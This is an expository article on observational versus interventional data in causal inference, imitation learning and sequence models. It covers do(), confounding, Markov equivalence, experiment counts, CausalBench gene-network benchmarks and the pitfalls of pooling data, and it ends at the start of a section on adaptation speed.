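# Learning from interventional and observational data in imitation learning and sequence models

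## What observational and interventional data are

Observational data record variables whose values were determined by their usual causes, some of which may be hidden from whoever uses the data. Interventional data record what happened after someone set a variable independently of its usual causes. A clinic's old files on who took a drug and who recovered are observational, because doctors prescribed the drug for reasons that may also affect recovery. If a coin flip decides who gets the drug, the data are interventional.

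The distinction between observational and interventional data comes from statistics and the theory of causation. It matters in machine learning because people train many systems on records and then let them act. Imitation learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a driving system, to copy an expert's recorded behavior. A language model learns to continue text that people wrote, and people then use it to answer questions or operate software. Records show which things tend to occur together, but an agent needs to know what its actions will cause, and the two can differ a lot.

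### Structural causal models and do()

Researchers usually make this precise with a structural causal model, a framework that the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop. The model is a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects, plus a rule for each variable that produces it from its causes and some noise. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, write the rule as x_i = f_i(Pa_i, ε_i), where Pa_i stands for the direct causes of x_i, its "parents" in the graph, and ε_i for everything outside the model that affects x_i. If the noise terms are independent of one another, the joint probability of all the variables is the product of p(x_i | Pa_i) over every variable.

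A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. In Lange and Kording's example, students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades. Aptitude plausibly explains both, so a struggling student should not expect to raise their grades by spending less time on problem sets. When a model omits a confounder, the noise terms of the two variables it affects become dependent. Assuming independent noise therefore means assuming there are no hidden confounders, which Lange and Kording regard as an approximation at best.

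Conditioning on X = x in such a model means keeping only the cases in which X happened to equal x and looking at the other variables in those cases, which gives P(Y | X = x). The operation do(X = x) instead replaces the rule for X with the constant x, leaves every other rule alone, and runs the model. The factor for X drops out of the product, and the other factors stay the same. In Lange and Kording's example, turning on a hose wets the ground but doesn't change how rain wets it. It is also an assumption that an intervention can change one mechanism without changing any other, and Lange and Kording note that some critics doubt this is possible in many real systems.

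P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution Y would have in a population if someone set X to x for every member. P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among the members whose X is x without intervention. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) points out that these members may differ systematically from the rest of the population.

### A worked example: shorts and ice cream

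Suppose the sun shines on half of all days. A certain person wears shorts with probability 0.9 when it is sunny and 0.1 when it is not, and buys ice cream with probability 0.8 when it is sunny and 0.2 when it is not. Shorts have no effect on ice cream. Over 1,000 typical days the record would look like this:

| Weather and clothes | Days | Days with ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, shorts | 450 | 360 |
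| Sun, no shorts | 50 | 40 |
| No sun, shorts | 50 | 10 |
| No sun, no shorts | 450 | 90 |

The person wore shorts on 500 days and bought ice cream on 370 of them, so P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.74. We can also calculate this from the probabilities. The chance of sun given shorts is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9, so the chance of ice cream given shorts is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. On days without shorts, the chance of ice cream is 0.26.

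Suppose a friend hides all the long trousers, so the person wears shorts whatever the weather. The sun still shines on half the days, and the weather still affects whether the person buys ice cream, so P(ice cream | do(shorts)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The probability is also 0.5 if the friend hides the shorts instead. The gap of 0.48 in the record helps predict whether someone in shorts has bought ice cream, but none of it is caused by the shorts.

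The gap between observational and interventional probabilities can be arbitrarily close to 1. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) works through the limiting case, in which X and Y are exact copies of a hidden variable U that equals 1 with probability p. Observing X = 1 makes it certain that Y = 1, but setting X to 1 leaves the probability that Y = 1 at p, which can be very small.

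What changes between the two calculations is the weight on each kind of weather. Im and Cho (2023), in *Active & Passive Causal Inference*, give the general formula for an action A, an outcome Y and a recorded confounder X:

P(Y = y | do(A = a)) = Σ_x P(X = x) · P(Y = y | A = a, X = x).

Conditioning uses the weight P(X = x | A = a) instead of the P(X = x) in this formula. Observational data can therefore sometimes answer a question about intervention. Anyone who has the full table above can compute 0.5 × (360/450) + 0.5 × (10/50) = 0.5 without intervening on what the person wears. This calculation requires some sunless days on which the person wore shorts, since otherwise the second fraction would be 0/0. It also requires the weather column. Without that column, only the 0.74 and the 0.26 remain, and they fit equally well with a world in which wearing shorts makes people want ice cream.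 This is why observational data alone generally don't determine the causal structure.

Confounding is one reason why observing a variable can support different conclusions from setting it, and the direction of causation is another. In Im and Cho's example, a thermometer in a cup of coffee reads 70 degrees. The reading is good evidence that the coffee is hot, but forcing the needle up to 70 does not heat the coffee. Heating the coffee does raise the reading, and in that direction P(reading | hot) and P(reading | do(hot)) are equal.

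A randomized controlled trial is the standard way to carry out do() in practice. The trial assigns treatment at random, so a patient's circumstances can't influence whether they get it, and the plain conditional probabilities in the trial's data approximate the interventional ones.

### Policies and sequence models

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has seen to its next action, usually by giving each possible action a probability. Behavior cloning is the simplest way to learn a policy from an expert. It uses recorded pairs (s, a) of situations and expert actions. As *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) describes, training adjusts the policy f to maximize the average of log f(a | s) over these pairs. This is supervised learning with the expert's actions as labels. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states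 that the method assumes that the expert acts optimally and that the demonstration data are sufficient to infer the right action in any given state. The second assumption fails when the expert knew something that was not recorded.

A sequence model predicts each element of a sequence from the earlier ones by assigning it a probability P(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t). A language model is a sequence model whose elements are tokens (words or pieces of words). At every position in a text, next-token training raises the log-probability that the model assigns to the token that actually came next. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats this as a special case of behavior cloning, in which the text so far is the situation, the next token is the action and the human writer is the expert. Results about cloned drivers can therefore be relevant to language models,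 though developers usually train these models further on their own outputs after next-token training.

### Shifts in the inputs and shifts in the relation

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It has two forms, which need different remedies. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and target stays the same. In concept shift, that relation changes, so the same input goes with a different distribution of targets.

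A model that predicts ice cream from weather and clothes remains correct when it is used in a town where the sun shines on 90% of days. Sunny days are more common there, but the chance of ice cream on a sunny day is still 0.8. This is covariate shift. A model that predicts from clothes alone becomes inaccurate, because sunshine, the hidden cause, is more common, and this changes the relation between clothes and ice cream even though people's taste for ice cream is the same. The chance of ice cream given shorts rises from 0.74 to about 0.79, and the chance given no shorts rises from 0.26 to 0.50.

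An intervention can cause concept shift without changing how often each input appears. Suppose a coin flip determines the person's clothes in the original town. Shorts still appear on half the days, as in the training data, but the chance of ice cream given shorts drops to 0.5. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs would therefore miss the shift.

Roboticists mostly worry about covariate shift. *BlenDAgger* (2026), for instance, uses the term for a manipulation task, where each action helps determine the next situation and a policy's errors can lead it to situations absent from the demonstrations. The right action there may be well defined, but the policy has no examples of it. This description holds only if the policy's inputs contain everything relevant to the choice. If a relevant cause is hidden, the robot can face both kinds of shift at once.

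### Three uses of "intervention"

Under the definition of do(), "intervention" has the narrow meaning that something outside the system fixes a variable, and the variable's usual causes no longer affect it. Lange and Kording's general form is wider and allows replacing a variable's rule with any other rule. Setting the variable to a constant is a special case. Two other uses of "intervention" are common in the literature on agents.

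*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) argues that when a sequence model generates an action, its later inferences must treat that action as an intervention and treat what it then observes from the environment as ordinary evidence. For example, a program in a windowless room, trained on the record without the weather column, might pick shorts for the person to wear. In the record, shorts were a sign of sun, but the program chose them without knowing the weather, so they provide no evidence about it and the correct probability of ice cream is 0.5. A program that conditions on its own choice as if it were an observation would forecast 0.74, an error the paper calls self-delusion.

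Calling an agent's action an intervention does not specify which variable the agent has set. *Decision making, symmetry and structure* (Johnston, Ong and Williamson, 2025) discusses a novelist who fits a causal model to sales data and finds that it predicts more sales under do(genre = romance) than under do(genre = science fiction). But the novelist can only try to write a romance. Many steps separate that decision from a bookseller's label, and a practiced science fiction writer may write a poor romance. Body mass index raises the same difficulty, since dieting and gastric surgery both lower it but may affect health differently. Johnston and colleagues prove that identifying actions with interventions is sometimes justified. A central condition, which they call precedent, is that others have already done everything the decision maker could do, in the same range of circumstances, and that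 the data include the consequences. They also need an observed conditional independence and a technical assumption about how causal mechanisms vary.

In robotics, an "intervention" is often a person taking over from the robot. Takeover is the clearer word. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, had a human expert watch a partly trained driving policy, seize control when the car entered what the expert judged an unsafe region, steer it back and then hand over again. The training set grew only by the expert's actions during these recoveries. (Takeover is one kind of expert correction among several. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also describes algorithms that ask an expert to label situations the robot has reached, and robots that request help.)

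A takeover overrides the robot's policy from outside, but it depends heavily on the situation, whereas do() requires independence from it. Kelly and colleagues build this dependence into their notation, in which the expert acts on the full state of the world and the learner acts only on an observation of it. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on when people step in. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. They took over after the robot's estimated prospects had stopped improving, or had worsened, over a stretch of steps. The quality of the robot's current action, relative to the best available one, was nearly the same whether or not they took over.

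So stalling causes takeovers, and presumably also makes failure more likely. Someone comparing runs with and without takeovers could easily conclude that human help does harm. If the record contains the robot's recent history, an analyst can adjust for stalling just as for the sun. If people reacted to something the sensors missed, the analyst can't make that adjustment, and the data are observational with respect to the takeover's effect, even though researchers classify them as interventional.

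### Active and passive learning

Whether data are interventional depends on how a variable got its value, not on whether the learner helped produce the data. A passive learner trains on a fixed record it did not help make, while an active learner chooses what to ask, try or look at next. Both kinds of learner are trained on observational data in some cases and interventional data in others.

| | Observational data | Interventional data |
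|---|---|---|
| **Passive learner** | A model trained on a clinic's old prescription files | The reader of a published randomized trial |
| **Active learner** | A program that picks which X-rays a radiologist should label next | A child who puts batteries into a circuit to find out which ones work |

People most often overlook the case of someone who reads about a trial without running it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, observe that experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper. The same is true for a language model trained on internet text, which includes many reports of people trying things and describing the results, from journal articles to accounts of fixing a bug.

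Choosing its queries can let the program with the X-rays learn from fewer labels. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes the standard setting, in which the learner picks an input and receives a label drawn from the usual distribution for that input. To locate a cutoff on a line to within ε when the labels contain no mistakes, a passive learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels. An active learner can halve the interval with each query, so it needs on the order of log(1/ε), or roughly ten labels when the passive learner needs a thousand. But the queries don't change anything about the patients, so choosing them well doesn't remove a confounder from the data.

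The child with the batteries, an example from *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships* (Jiang and Lucas, 2024), gets both benefits. With two batteries there are four possibilities (neither works, only the first, only the second, or both). If one good battery is enough to light the lamp, testing a single battery eliminates two of the four, whether or not the lamp lights.

Some introductions merge the two distinctions. Im and Cho class randomized trials as "active" methods and techniques for existing datasets as "passive" ones. *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (2018) goes further and defines observational data by the learner's lack of control over the action of interest. This definition causes few problems when the person analyzing the data also ran the experiment, but it would misclassify data from other people's experiments as observational when a model is trained on them.

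Merging them also makes comparisons between active and passive learners hard to interpret, because the active learner may gain from something other than better data. Brod, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Do it yourself*, tested this with 95 children aged 5 to 7 who were learning what determines how much water an object displaces. One group predicted each outcome before seeing it. The other group watched the predictions of a fictitious child, which the researchers had matched to each participant's own starting beliefs. The children who made predictions scored 91% on the final test, compared with 81% for those who watched, and 75% compared with 67% on problems that required applying the idea elsewhere. The effects are modest, and the groups' improvement from first test to final test did not differ significantly. But both groups saw the same kind of evidence and neither could choose what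 to test, so any advantage must come from the children's engagement.

A dataset can also be interventional about one variable and observational about another. In a drug trial, for example, researchers assign the drug but not the patients' diets. Expert demonstrations in imitation learning vary in the same way. In one of Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the expert sets each of five variables in turn to see what it affects. The demonstrations are therefore interventional about those variables, and a learner that only imitates them still receives the results of experiments. A driver's recordings are observational about braking. If the driver acts only on what the camera also captured, conditioning on the camera image and the braking still gives the same forecast as setting the brake by hand. But if the driver brakes on hearing a siren and the recording has no sound, braking is a good predictor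 of an ambulance in the data, and a model that conditions on its own braking will predict one every time it brakes.

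## What interventions reveal about causal structure

Suppose A and B are correlated, no hidden confounder affects them, and someone wants to know which is the cause. Collecting more observational data often doesn't help. Any joint distribution of two variables factors in both orders:

P(A, B) = P(A) · P(B | A) = P(B) · P(A | B).

The first product describes a world where A takes its value first and then affects B (A→B), and the second describes the reverse (B→A). A learner that can represent any conditional distribution will fit the record equally well with either arrow.

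The tie between the two causal directions can persist even if the learner considers only very simple mechanisms. Lungu, Dhir and colleagues (2026) show this in *The relative value of interventional and observational samples* for linear Gaussian models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus Gaussian noise. Let A have mean 0 and variance s², and let B = wA + noise, where the noise has variance t². The reverse model gives the same distribution if B has variance w²s² + t² and A = vB + noise, where v = ws²/(w²s² + t²) and the noise has variance s²t²/(w²s² + t²). For example, if w, s² and t² are all 1, the reverse model gives B a variance of 2 and sets A to B/2 plus noise of variance 1/2. In both models A has variance 1, B has variance 2 and their covariance is 1, and these values fully determine a Gaussian distribution with mean zero.

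The two models disagree as soon as someone sets a variable:

| Intervention | If A→B | If B→A |
|---|---|---|
| do(A = 2) | B has mean 2, variance 1 | B has mean 0, variance 2 |
| do(B = 2) | A has mean 0, variance 1 | A has mean 1, variance 1/2 |

Lungu and colleagues also prove that, as observational data grow, the probability a Bayesian assigns to the true causal direction converges to a constant below 1 if there are no interventional data. The constant depends on the prior over w and the variances. It need not be 1/2, so it can look like evidence for one direction, and in one of their simulations it favored the wrong one.

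### Markov equivalence

With more than two variables, observational data can sometimes reveal the direction of an arrow. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences, which is the case when they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2024, *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data*). The skeleton is the set of pairs of variables with an arrow between them, regardless of its direction. A v-structure consists of two variables that both have arrows into a third but have no arrow between them.

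The chains X→Y→Z and X←Y←Z and the fork X←Y→Z are Markov equivalent. In all three, X and Z are dependent but become independent once Y is known. In X→Y←Z, X and Z are independent but become dependent once Y is known. For instance, a dead battery and an empty tank are roughly independent, but if a car won't start and its tank is full, a dead battery becomes more likely. This arrangement, in which two variables that aren't directly connected both point to a third, is called a v-structure. With enough observational data, we can therefore distinguish X→Y←Z from the other three graphs, but we can't tell those three apart. (This assumes faithfulness, meaning that no effects cancel exactly and create extra independences.) The worst case is a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables, since it has no v-structures. With five such variables, all 120 possible causal orders fit the data equally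 well.

A hard intervention removes every arrow into the variable it sets. Two observationally equivalent graphs remain indistinguishable only if, in every experiment, the remaining graphs have the same skeleton and v-structures. The chains X→Y→Z and Z→Y→X and the fork X←Y→Z are observationally equivalent. Setting Y leaves only Y→Z in the first chain and only Y→X in the second, but leaves the fork intact, so one experiment distinguishes all three. Setting X distinguishes the first chain from the other two graphs but cannot distinguish those two from each other, because both are left with only a link between Y and Z. How much an intervention narrows the set of candidate graphs therefore depends on its target. A soft intervention, which changes how a variable responds to its causes without cutting it off from them, can also help because the change spreads to the variable's effects and not to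 its causes.

### Getting direction from observation alone

Some assumptions make it possible to infer causal direction without an experiment. Lungu and colleagues summarize a 2006 result by Shimizu and colleagues, who showed that observational data identify the whole causal graph if the mechanisms are linear and the noise is not Gaussian. For example, let A be +1 or −1 by a fair coin flip, and let B be A plus a second, independent coin flip worth +1 or −1. Then B is −2, 0 or 2. Subtracting A from B leaves the second flip, which is independent of A. When predicting A from B instead, the best linear prediction is B/2. Its error is 0 when B is −2 or 2, and +1 or −1 when B is 0. The error depends on B, so no linear model with independent noise runs from B to A. This test doesn't work with Gaussian variables, because the error of the best linear prediction is then independent of the predictor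 in both directions.

Additive noise models extend the idea to nonlinear relations. They assume B = f(A) + noise, with the noise independent of A. If f is nonlinear, usually no model of this form fits from B to A, even when the noise is Gaussian. Researchers have also tried other clues to causal direction, such as how fast a model adapts after a change in the data.

These methods can't confirm their own assumption that the noise is additive. Someone could build a machine that draws B first (−2, 0 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4), then gives A the sign of B, or flips a coin for A if B is 0. Its output has exactly the same distribution as the two coin flips, but B is now the cause. The method rules this machine out because the machine's noise isn't additive, but the data alone can't rule it out. If there is a hidden confounder, both candidate models are wrong, and one may fit slightly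 better for reasons unrelated to causal direction.

A third assumption is that all the noise terms in a linear Gaussian model have the same variance. Peters and Bühlmann proved that the causal graph is identifiable under this assumption. It selects A→B in the Gaussian example above, where both noise variances are 1, because the variances in the reverse model are 2 and 1/2. But if B is recorded in units twice as large, every value of B is halved. The noise variances for A→B become 1 and 1/4, and those for B→A become 1/2 and 1/2. The assumption now selects B→A, which is the wrong direction, although only the units have changed.

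### How many experiments are enough

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, ask how few experiments can determine a graph of N variables. They assume that there are no hidden common causes, feedback or selection bias, and that there is enough data to reveal exactly which independences hold. Each experiment randomizes some set of variables, possibly none, and records all N variables.

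An experiment's information about the causal relation between two variables, V1 and V2, depends on whether it randomizes one, both or neither. If it randomizes only V1, it shows whether there is an arrow from V1 to V2. If there isn't, there may still be an arrow from V2 to V1. If it randomizes neither, it shows whether an arrow connects them but may not show the direction. If it randomizes both, it reveals nothing about the pair. In the worst case, every pair therefore needs one experiment that randomizes exactly one of its variables and a second that randomizes either only the other variable or neither.

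If each experiment can randomize only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough for any N above 2, and in the worst case no strategy needs fewer, even one that plans each experiment after seeing the earlier results. If experiments can randomize any number of variables at once, the count is ⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. For five variables this means four experiments in the first case and three in the second. Here is one design with three:

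| Experiment | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 | V5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | randomize | – | – | randomize |
| 2 | – | – | randomize | – | randomize |
| 3 | – | – | – | randomize | – |

Experiment 1 randomizes both V2 and V5, so it cannot show whether there is an arrow between them. Experiment 2 shows whether V5 affects V2, and experiment 3, which randomizes neither, shows whether an arrow connects them. For V4 and V5, experiment 1 tests whether V5 affects V4, and experiment 3 tests whether V4 affects V5. The experiments also provide the tests needed for the other eight pairs.

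Two experiments can't be enough to determine the causal structure of five variables. A variable can be randomized in neither experiment, only the first, only the second, or both, so at least two of the five must share a pattern, and no experiment then randomizes one of them without the other. Four variables could each have a different pattern, but they would still need a third experiment. One of them would be randomized in both experiments, so if it had no effect on another variable, we couldn't tell whether that variable causes it or there is no causal link between them.

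Randomizing several variables in each experiment reduces the number of experiments needed, and the reduction grows quickly with the number of variables. A thousand variables take 999 experiments if each randomizes one variable, but only 10 if each can randomize about half of them. If the experimenter can randomize only a few variables at once, the number falls in between. By Eberhardt and colleagues' formula, 16 variables take 15 experiments with one variable randomized in each, 7 with up to four, and 5 with no limit.

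These counts don't include the number of samples each experiment needs. They also don't hold if there are hidden causes. For that case, the three conjectured that N single-variable experiments, or 2 log₂ N experiments that each set several variables, would be enough. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf, 2025) gives an example of two models that single-variable experiments can't tell apart. The variables are binary, and an unrecorded C affects A1, A2 and Y. In one model Y can be 1 only if A1 is 1, and in the other A1 has no direct effect on Y. The two models agree on all observational data and on every experiment that sets one variable. They differ only when A1 is set to 0 and A2 to 1 together, which makes Y = 1 impossible in the first model and possible in the second. The example doesn't refute the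 conjecture, because A1 copies C exactly, which violates the faithfulness assumption. But with hidden causes, some questions about structure may need joint interventions.

### What each kind of sample is worth

Real experiments have limited data, and interventional samples usually cost more than observational ones. Lungu and colleagues analyze this trade-off for two Gaussian variables. A Bayesian learner has N samples, of which a fraction η are observational and the rest come from setting one particular variable to the value y. If one variable affects the other, the probability the learner assigns to wrong causal structures shrinks roughly like e^(−N·D), where D depends on η. Because D is in the exponent, even a small change in η can change this probability a lot. If neither variable affects the other, the probability shrinks much more slowly, like 1/√N for any η, because a model with a very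 weak effect fits the data almost as well as a model with none.

Suppose A→B is true and the experimenter sets the cause. Write V for the usual variance of B, w²s² + t², and U for w²y² + t², the average of B² under the intervention. Then

D(η) = ½ · log[ (ηV + (1 − η)U) / (V^η · (t²)^(1−η)) ].

In the simulations of this case, D was 0.53 when 10% of the samples were observational, 0.30 at 50% and 0.07 at 90%. Reducing the error to one in a million requires N·D to be about 13.8, which takes 26, 46 and 197 samples respectively. About 23, 23 and 20 of these are interventional. In this example, nearly all of the reduction in error comes from the interventional samples, and the 177 observational samples in the last mixture replace about three of them.

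Observational data is sometimes more useful than this, even when the intervention sets the cause. If someone sets A to 0, its mean, B has mean 0 whether A causes B or B causes A. The only sign that A is the cause is that B varies less than usual, and observational data is needed to show how much B usually varies. Lungu and colleagues show that, for the same total N, a mix of the two kinds of data beats nearly pure interventional data if y is close enough to the mean and the effect is neither very weak nor very strong. In the example with w, s² and t² equal to 1, y has to be within about 0.43 of the mean. When y is more than one standard deviation from the mean, replacing interventional samples with observational ones always slows learning.

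If the experimenter sets the effect instead, a mix is always best. Setting B leaves A alone, which is also what would happen if the two were unrelated. Observational data are needed to show that there is a connection, and interventional data to show that it doesn't run from B to A. The exponent is

D(η) = ½ · log[ 1 − η²w²s² / (ηV + (1 − η)y²) ] + (η/2) · log(V/t²),

which is zero at both extremes. With w, s² and t² equal to 1 and y = 2, it peaks at about 0.14, when roughly 65% of the samples are observational. Setting the cause to 2 gives an exponent of up to 0.80. An experimenter who doesn't know the direction can't choose the more informative target in advance, of course.

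These results all hold the total number of samples, N, fixed. If only the number of interventional samples is fixed, adding observational samples improves the rate in every case Lungu and colleagues plot, though sometimes only slightly. The theory covers two variables with linear mechanisms and no hidden confounder, and it assumes the learner knows which samples are interventional.

### CausalBench: interventions that did not help

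Gene networks are a good test of whether these advantages hold in practice, because biologists can intervene on hundreds of genes. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from two experiments in which researchers used the gene-editing technology CRISPR to suppress single genes and then measured gene activity in each cell. The dataset for K562, a leukemia cell line, has 162,751 cells and interventions on 622 genes. The dataset for RPE1, a retinal cell line, has 162,733 cells and interventions on 383 genes. Only about 11,000 cells in each dataset are observational.

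The K562 data, as processed in *PSGRN* (Song, Deng and colleagues, 2026), contain 622 genes and an intervention on each. By number alone, these interventions should be enough to identify the causal structure, since Eberhardt and colleagues' theorem requires 621.

Nobody knows the true network, so the benchmark scores predictions with held-out cells. For each predicted arrow from gene i to gene j, it compares j's activity in cells where i was suppressed with j's activity in untouched cells. The main score is the Wasserstein distance between these two distributions of activity, averaged over all predicted arrows. A second score, the false omission rate, estimates how often suppressing one gene affects another when the predicted graph has no path between them.

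Methods that used the interventions did no better than methods that ignored them. The clearest comparison is between GES, which searches for the graph that best fits observational data, and GIES, its extension to interventional data. GIES didn't outperform GES on either cell line, K562 or RPE1, and on RPE1 it got worse as the data included interventions on more genes. GRNBoost, which predicts each gene's activity from the others and doesn't use causal theory, ranked first overall on K562.

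Chevalley and colleagues point to several likely reasons. Most of the methods couldn't handle all the genes at once, so the team split the genes into groups and ran the methods on each group separately. A gene in one group that affects two genes in another then becomes a hidden confounder. Gene regulation also has feedback loops, which most of the methods can't represent, and the cells were at different stages of the cell cycle when measured. These conditions violate the theorems' assumptions, so the result doesn't contradict the theory, but it does mean that an algorithm can easily fail to benefit from interventional data.

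### What later work changed

A public contest in 2023 asked for methods that used the interventions better. Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues (2023), in *The CausalBench challenge*, report the results. These are the main scores on K562, where higher is better, with a quarter of the interventional data and with all of it:

| Method | 25% of interventional data | All interventional data |
|---|---|---|
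| Mean Difference (top 1,000 pairs) | 0.401 | 0.590 |
| SparseRC | 0.291 | 0.357 |
| DCDI-G | 0.175 | 0.183 |
| GIES | 0.153 | 0.155 |
| GRNBoost (ignores interventions) | – | 0.133 |

Mean Difference is hardly a causal discovery method. For each pair of genes i and j, it takes the average activity of gene j in cells where gene i was suppressed, subtracts gene j's average in untouched cells, and lists the pairs with the largest differences. SparseRC, another contest entry, fits a linear graph and drops the suppressed gene's equation. DCDI-G and GIES, two older causal methods, barely improved with four times as much interventional data. GRNBoost had the lowest false omission rate, 0.126 against 0.170 for Mean Difference, so it missed fewer effects.

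Mean Difference's top score is less impressive than it looks because the method ranks pairs by nearly the same quantity that the benchmark measures. To score well, it mostly needs effects in the training cells to appear again in the held-out cells. If gene i affects j only through k, the method will still list i→j. It also can't predict the effects of a gene that nobody has suppressed. The organizers acknowledge both limits, which apply to the other leading entries to some degree. The contest showed that the data contained a strong signal that earlier algorithms had failed to use, but it didn't show that anyone had recovered the causal graph.

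The contest's winners developed their entry into PSGRN. It labels strongly correlated gene pairs as probable arrows, then refines the labels with a classifier trained on average gene activity with and without interventions. On K562, Song and colleagues measured how many of its top 1,000 pairs had a statistically significant effect in held-out cells. The share was 70% with observational data alone, 81% with the smallest fraction of the interventions, and 99.5% with all of them. They also tested PSGRN on genes whose interventions they had left out of training, for which Mean Difference can't make predictions. PSGRN's average effect size on these genes was more than double GRNBoost's. PSGRN also matched known interactions in biological databases better than Mean Difference did, but these databases overrepresent genes with correlated activity, which may favor a method that starts from correlations.

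The most informative follow-up is *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026), because it includes simulated cells for which the true network is known. Sprengel and Velten scored methods from 0 to 1 on a mix of precision (the share of predicted arrows that are real) and recall (the share of real arrows that a method finds), with more weight on precision. With ten genes and no measurement noise, two neural methods that use interventions did best, AVICI with 0.92 and DCDI with 0.90. Mean Difference scored 0.80 and GIES 0.76. As the theory predicts, GRNBoost2, which doesn't use the interventions explicitly, did worse, scoring 0.53, and many of its errors were arrows pointing the wrong way.

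That result didn't hold under harder conditions. GIES's score fell to 0.30 with 40 genes in a more realistic network, where a few genes regulate many others. Simulated measurement noise hurt AVICI and DCDI most, and with both 40 genes and noise, Mean Difference performed best. DCDI also needed thousands of samples to become competitive. On real melanoma cells, Mean Difference tended to score highest, and the causal methods were unreliable. When Sprengel and Velten ran the methods that could handle all 221 genes, no two of the resulting networks shared more than 4.8% of their combined arrows, so at most one of them can be close to right.

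### Why pooling the two kinds of data fails

A simpler way to waste interventional data is to mix them with observational data without recording which is which. In the record of shorts and ice cream, the chance of ice cream on a day with shorts was 0.74, or 370 of 500 days. If we add 1,000 days on which a coin flip chose the clothes, about 500 will have shorts, and about 250 of those will also have ice cream. The chance of ice cream given shorts in the pooled record is then (370 + 250)/1,000 = 0.62. This is wrong both for ordinary days, where the chance is 0.74, and for coin-flip days, where it is 0.5. Collecting more days in the same proportion would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

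Kekić and colleagues found the same problem in a larger simulation. Five actions affect an outcome Y, and each action shares a hidden confounder with Y. The goal is to predict Y when someone sets all five actions, using observational data and experiments that set one action each. They assume that the contributions of the five actions and their confounders add up. Under this assumption,

The expected outcome when we intervene on all five actions equals the expected outcome when we only observe them, plus a correction for each action:

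E[Y | do(a₁, …, a₅)] = E[Y | a₁, …, a₅] + Σ_j ( E[Y | a₁, …, do(a_j), …, a₅] − E[Y | a₁, …, a₅] ).

Each correction is the difference in the expected outcome between setting that action by intervention and observing it, with the other four actions observed in both cases.

Each term in the sum is the correction for the confounding of one action, and computing it requires knowing which data came from which experiment. Over 100 random models, with a million samples from each source, an estimator of this form came close to one trained directly on joint interventions. An estimator trained on the pooled data did clearly worse. (Keeping the sources apart has its own cost. It took over ten times as many samples as direct training on joint interventions to reach similar accuracy.)

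A neural network trained on pooled observational and interventional data can fail on interventional data even when the input fully determines the correct answer. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, trained a network to infer two binary variables, A and B, from a point's position in a windmill-shaped cloud. A determines the blade, and B determines the distance from the center. In the observational data B always equals A, while in the interventional data B is set by a coin flip. A can always be inferred from the position, but the boundary between the blades is complicated, and B is easier to infer. With 39,600 observational and 400 interventional training points, the network identified A correctly for 99.97% of observational test points and 58.56% of interventional ones. Always guessing the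 more common value of A would have been right about 60% of the time.

Raising the share of interventional training points to half brought accuracy on interventional test points to only 76.87%. For a linear version of the problem with noisy inputs, Sreekumar and Boddeti prove that the best predictor on the pooled data gives weight to B's signal as long as any observational data remain. The shortcut is therefore optimal for the training problem as posed, so better optimization wouldn't remove it.

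Their remedy penalizes the network during training if its internal features for A and B depend on each other. The penalty applies only to the interventional data, where A and B are independent. This raised accuracy to 87.94% when half the data were interventional. When only 1% were interventional, accuracy reached 67.5%, or 78.4% if training also showed both kinds of data equally often.

Researchers can safely pool datasets if they keep each row labelled with its source. Chen and colleagues use a framework called joint causal inference, which stacks all the datasets into one table and adds a column for each experiment to mark its rows. Methods for observational data can then treat these columns as extra variables, with the constraint that nothing in the system affects them. An arrow from an experiment's column to a variable in the learned causal graph means that the experiment acted on that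 variable, so the approach works even if nobody recorded what the experimenters changed.

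## Inferring causal direction from adaptation speed, and whether it works for text

How quickly a model adapts to an intervention can also reveal causal direction, even when the learner knows that something changed but not what. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that a model with the right causal direction needs fewer new examples to adapt than a model with the wrong one.

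### Why the right direction should adapt faster

In the earlier example, sun makes a person more likely to wear shorts. One model of these two variables stores P(sun) and the chance of shorts in each kind of weather. Another stores P(shorts) and the chance of sun given each choice of clothes. The two fit the original record equally well. Now suppose the person moves to a town where the sun shines on 90% of days instead of half:

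| Model | Stored probability | Old town | New town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun → shorts | Sun | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| | Shorts, given sun | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| | Shorts, given no sun | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Shorts → sun | Shorts | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| | Sun, given shorts | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| | Sun, given no shorts | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The model with the right direction has to change one number, and the other model has to change all three.

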